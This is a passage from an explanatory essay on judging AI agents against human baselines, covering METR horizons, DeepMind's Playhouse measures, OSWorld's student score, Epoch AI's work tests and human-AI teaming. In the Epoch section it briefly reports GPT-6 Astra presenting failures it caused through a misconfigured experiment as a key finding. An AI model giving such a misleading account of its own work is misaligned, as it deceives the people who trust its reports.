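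METR's January revision shows how much the choice of tasks can affect results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new collection of tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software.

Both METR and TasteVal estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw new sets of tasks and agent runs from the existing ones, recalculate the result each time, and measure how much it varies. In TasteVal, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, because a model's ratio can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another.

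METR's main analysis takes each human time as given, and TasteVal's confidence intervals treat the best expert's performance as exact, so neither treats the people as a sample. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in METR's human times widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. This modest increase does not cover systematic errors, such as recruiting unusually fast people.

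The omission could matter more in TasteVal, where the baseline for each task depends on one person. Suppose three experts attempted a task and researchers drew three from that group at random, allowing repeats. The best expert would be missing from (2/3)³, or about 30%, of the draws, and the baseline would be lower in those draws. But no draw could include an expert better than those three, so bootstrapping can't show how much higher the baseline might have been. Researchers would have to recruit more experts to find that out.

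### What to report about the people

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop it. One problem they describe is that developers claim a model scores above the human average without defining how expert those humans were.

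If a test has a human baseline, the standard requires developers to describe the sample and how they recruited it. They should also report statistics on human performance, how the human test differed from the AI test, and how they elicited people's performance. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Most of this also applies to tests of games or software.

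A useful report gives the number of people, the number of attempts, and how many people attempted each task. It also gives people's qualifications, including their experience with the particular game, program or project. Recruitment matters because volunteers, contractors and the researchers' own staff may differ in skill and motivation. METR, for example, used employees for its shortest tasks and outside contractors for most of the others.

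Researchers should report how much time participants had, their pay and bonuses, any practice or feedback they received, and what happened when someone gave up. They should also report how many attempts they excluded and why, separating failures from rule violations and technical problems. They should describe any differences between the participants' test and the agent's, including tools, instructions, and the number of attempts allowed.

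Researchers should state whether the human baseline is an average, a median or the best of several attempts. STREAM's summary lists uncertainty measures under the model's performance, but they are just as necessary for the human score. If researchers publish the results for each person and task, with names removed, others can calculate that uncertainty or replace a best-of-three baseline with an average.

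## What it shows when an agent matches the human score

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the model's ARC-AGI-3 result as effectively human parity on that benchmark. His statement, printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, covers one collection of games. To conclude that an agent is as able as people in some wider domain, one has to assume more than an equal score:

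1. The agent and people have the same score on these tasks.
2. The conditions were fair to both.
3. The human score reflects what people are able to do.
4. The scoring rule tracks the ability, so that more able performers score higher.
5. The tasks represent the domain.
6. Therefore, the agent is as able as people in that domain.

Matching the human score may be poor evidence of matching human ability if the agent and the people worked under different conditions, or if poor pay or fatigue lowered the human score. Even when the comparison is fair and the people are well motivated, equal scores show only that both are equally good at getting a program to record successes on the chosen tasks. Whether those successes are evidence of ability depends on the scoring rule and the choice of tasks.

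### Scripted scores and live human judgement

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team tested whether scripted scores agree with people's judgments in live sessions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares versions of the team's Playhouse agent that differ in size, design and amount of training data. The team ranked the versions by how often people judged them successful in those sessions, then checked how well three less resource-intensive measures reproduced the ranking.

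One measure was the log probability that an agent's policy gave to people's recorded actions, which is the quantity that imitation learning maximises. Another was the score on scripted tasks. The third was the Standardised Test Suite, the team's compromise, in which an agent takes over partway through a recorded session and people judge the video.

The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the agents identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The last column converts it into the chance that two randomly chosen agents are ranked in the same order on both measures, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

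| Measure | Rank correlation with live judgement | Same order for two random agents |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | 66% |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | 81% |

Random guessing would rank two agents correctly half the time, so a scripted score of this kind is a weak guide to which one people will find more capable. The correlations are also uncertain. The reported significance levels imply that the team compared about 19 agents, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks and 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite. The suite is probably the better guide, but 19 agents are too few to be sure.

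Scripted scores helped the team identify bad agents, but above a certain level of competence they became too noisy to trust. This is probably because an agent that can't find a ball will fail both the scripts and most live requests, whereas agents that have mastered the simple actions differ mainly on requests that no script covers. For example, most of the team's agents were bad at arranging objects, which none of the six Playroom scripts requires.

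Log probabilities have a different weakness. Every moment of a recording counts equally, and people do nothing at most of them. An agent can therefore predict human actions well on average and still miss the few, such as grabbing the right toy, that decide whether the task succeeds.

Live judgement is also an imperfect standard, because people tend to give weaker agents easier instructions. This narrows the gaps between agents and may have lowered all three correlations.

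### A wider test with human judges

The team built the Standardised Test Suite from a month of human sessions that it had kept out of training. It chose ten situations in each of 16 categories, including easy and hard cases in every category. People had improvised the instructions. Each agent continued all 160 situations ten times, which gave raters 1,600 videos per agent to judge.

The suite still can't test a real conversation or handing an object to someone, because the person who gave the instruction can no longer respond once the agent takes over. The team also points out that designers can choose situations that raise the correlation with live judgement. If they do, they should check the correlation again on agents that weren't used to make the choice, because some of the agreement may be luck.

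The team then evaluated more than 500 agents with the suite and raised scores on it by 24%. A measure that developers use this heavily may also stop tracking what people think. Nobody could check this for the team's best agent because it was too large to run at the speed that live sessions require.

### Why the measures had agreed in 2020

Two years earlier, the same group had found that its measures broadly agreed. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that a range of behavioural tests, including ratings of videos and live sessions, supported the conclusion that agents improved when training added interaction and extra learning objectives to plain imitation.

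Both findings can be true, because it is easier to detect a large improvement than to rank agents that are nearly equal. Suppose an agent's score on each measure is its ability plus an error peculiar to that measure. If abilities have variance V across the agents and the errors on each measure have variance E, the correlation between the two measures is

r = V / (V + E)

With standard deviations of 20 points for ability and 8 for the errors, r is 400/464, or 0.86. If developers then discard the weak agents and the standard deviation of ability falls to 8 points, r drops to 0.50, although neither measure has become less accurate.

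A narrower spread is probably only part of the explanation. The suite's correlation of 0.81 suggests the agents in the 2022 comparison still differed in ways live judges noticed, and the scripts missed some of those differences. Developers had also used scripted scores to guide their work, so part of a high score could reflect a good fit to the rules, as it did for the agent trained on scripted reward.

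The scoring rule is therefore least informative when an agent scores close to the human score, which is the result used to claim human parity. If people score 85% on a task, an agent that scores 20% is almost certainly worse at it. An agent that scores 84% may be as good as people, or may have learned only the few things that the scripts check.

### Matching an average of 73%

The team wrote that its agents appeared to match the average human annotator's score on the suite, roughly 73%. But expert players could score close to 100%. To find out why ordinary players did so much worse, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures.

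| Main cause of the recorded failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the robot | 2 |
| The rater was strict about what counted as complete | 15 |
| The answer or situation was ambiguous | 15 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

If the sample is typical, players made no attempt in about 7% of all sessions (a quarter of the 27% that failed). Leaving those sessions out raises the human score from 73% to 78%. Another 41 of the 100 sampled failures came from the judging. Some raters failed a player for typing an unnecessary message, or rejected a row of potted plants because the plants lay on their sides.

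Strict judging can lower agents' scores too, so it doesn't necessarily favour either side, but the missing attempts favour the agent because they lower the human score. An agent that scores 73% has matched a group of people who sometimes did nothing, and is still well short of what a practised player can do.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

A program can score a task only if someone can specify in advance what success looks like, so these tasks are not a random sample of useful work. To examine how much this matters for software tasks, METR researchers listed 16 features that make real work messier than a typical test, such as limited resources, an environment that changes during the task and the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each of their longer tasks a point for every feature it had.

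The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' human times would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points on average. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time on a task with two points would succeed about 36% of the time on an equally long task with five. This is a problem for the time horizon as a measure of ability, since two tasks that both take people an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

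Over time, however, performance improved at a similar pace on the tidier and the messier tasks, which suggests that agents were not only getting better at neat puzzles. There could still be a lasting gap. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of its horizon on tidy ones, and both double every 3.6 months. The messy horizon will then reach any given length two doublings, or about seven months, after the tidy one. Agents that match people on tidy tasks would therefore not yet match them on messy ones, but they might before long.

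METR tested models released from 2019 to 2025, so the penalty for messiness may have changed since. The results are also weak evidence about work as messy as writing a research paper, because no task had more than eight messiness points.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. It grades the results by hand. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score is the share of criteria it meets on the list used to judge an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

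The group published a second round in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

In the October results, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% on Epoch's work, although GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index and Fable 5.1 was behind it. A month later, two models tied on the index but were 17 points apart on the work. Some of this mismatch could be chance, because there were only about a dozen tasks. But an employer choosing between the November models would have learned little from the index about which one would do this work better.

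A model can average 82% without completing a single task, because a task is complete only when every item is met. If a task had ten items and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, it would do so about 1% of the time. Real items are not independent, and the ones a model misses can be the most important. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet many of the items and still mislead anyone who trusted it.

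Hong and colleagues found that models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgement or learning a style from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. A person sees such differences at once, but they would be hard to write into a scoring program.

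The result looks worse for AI partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a task that involved making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking future progress, but a set that excludes finished tasks can't show how much of the work models can already do. METR did the reverse with its shortest tasks, removing those that people failed.

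The 100% standard is also an expectation, which employees might not always meet themselves if their work were graded blind, item by item. The choice of human reference affected the result even within the November test. On a data-centre analysis task, two Claude models reached a contractor's level but not the employee standard.

### The students behind OSWorld's 72%

A human score can become a widely used target while few people remember whom it describes. The score for OSWorld, a collection of desktop software tasks, came from computer science students. *OSWorld* (2024) describes them as having basic software skills but no previous experience with the tasks or the programs. They completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes per task. Students tested in the same way completed 88% of a sample of 100 tasks from the web-browsing test WebArena.

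The paper describes 72.36% as human-level performance for people who don't know the software. Without that qualification, readers could easily mistake the figure for an office worker's score. An agent that exceeds 72.36% has outperformed students using an unfamiliar spreadsheet or image editor, and someone who uses those programs every day might score much higher. The best agent in the original paper, built on GPT-4, scored 12.24%.

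Even that overstated what the agent could do. The designers deliberately included 30 impossible tasks, such as requests for features that don't exist, and the right response is to declare them infeasible. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would therefore score 30/369, or 8.1%. With this as the floor, the GPT-4 agent's normalised score is

(12.24 − 8.13) / (72.36 − 8.13) ≈ 6%

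The floor matters less for an agent near the human score, but the mix of tasks still matters. The students' success rates were between 70.5% and 75% in all five categories, while agents' rates varied far more. The GPT-4 agent completed about 26% of the tasks in everyday and professional programs but only 3% of the 101 tasks that required several programs at once.

If that unevenness persisted, an agent could match the students' overall score while doing much worse on the harder tasks. An agent that completed 95% of the 268 single-program tasks would need to complete only 12% of the multi-program tasks to reach 72.36% overall, whereas the students completed 73% of the multi-program tasks. Anyone claiming parity should therefore report the results for each category as well as the total.

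Changes to the test can also make two scores look comparable when they aren't. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, almost exactly what the students scored on the original version. GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, which suggests that the new tasks are much longer, although an agent's speed also depends on its software. To compare the two, people would have to take OSWorld 2.0, or GPT-6 Astra would have to take working versions of the original tasks.

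### Should people and AI be tested together?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to comparing an agent working alone with a person working alone. They argue that many systems will work with people, so researchers should ask how much more a person can achieve with the AI than without it. They also worry that developers build what scores well on benchmarks, so benchmarks based on beating people encourage systems that replace people. Most solo tests give little credit for skills such as asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping someone learn.

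A better solo performer can even be a worse partner. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate by itself could reduce the value of the human-AI team, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong. An invented example shows how. Suppose a person checks an AI's answers, corrects every error they notice and never spoils a correct answer. If the AI is right a share a of the time and the person notices a share d of its errors, the team's success rate is

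t = a + (1 − a)d

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and makes obvious mistakes, and a person working with it notices and corrects 80% of them. Together they score 94%. If another AI is right 85% of the time but makes subtle mistakes, and the person notices and corrects only 20% of them, they score 88%. If people scored 80% alone, only the second AI would count as superhuman, but people would do better working with the first.

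How people and AI divide the work matters too. Kulveit and colleagues discuss a study by Chen and Chan, which found that non-experts wrote content closer to expert quality when a language model gave them feedback on their drafts. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse, because its text anchored their thinking. No one could have predicted either result from the model's solo score.

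Testing teams is slower and more expensive, and it raises all the same questions about which people to recruit and how much to let them practise, some of which may be harder to answer for teams. Schmutz and others found that people's trust in an AI teammate tends to fall over time because they overestimate the AI at first, so a one-hour session may be a poor guide to how a team would work together over a year.

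Kulveit and colleagues accept that autonomous ability still has to be measured. Their example is the self-driving car, which must be safe by itself even though it shares the road with human drivers and people monitor it. The same is true of any agent that a company intends to leave unsupervised. If a person has been catching its errors, the team's score doesn't show how many errors will get through without that person. In the example above, removing the person lowers the score from 94% to 70% with the first AI, but only from 88% to 85% with the second.

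Solo tests are also necessary for interpreting team results. On AppSci-Bench, people working with Claude Opus 4.8 scored only slightly higher than the model did alone. Without the model's solo score, the team scores would have looked like a success for collaboration. To find out what each partner contributes, researchers need to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same tasks.

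Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting the cost by screening new models with cheap solo tests and using simulated users to refine how a system works with people. They would reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. They warn that today's simulated users probably show too little of people's fatigue, emotions and biases, so a system that works well with a simulated partner may still do badly with a tired person.
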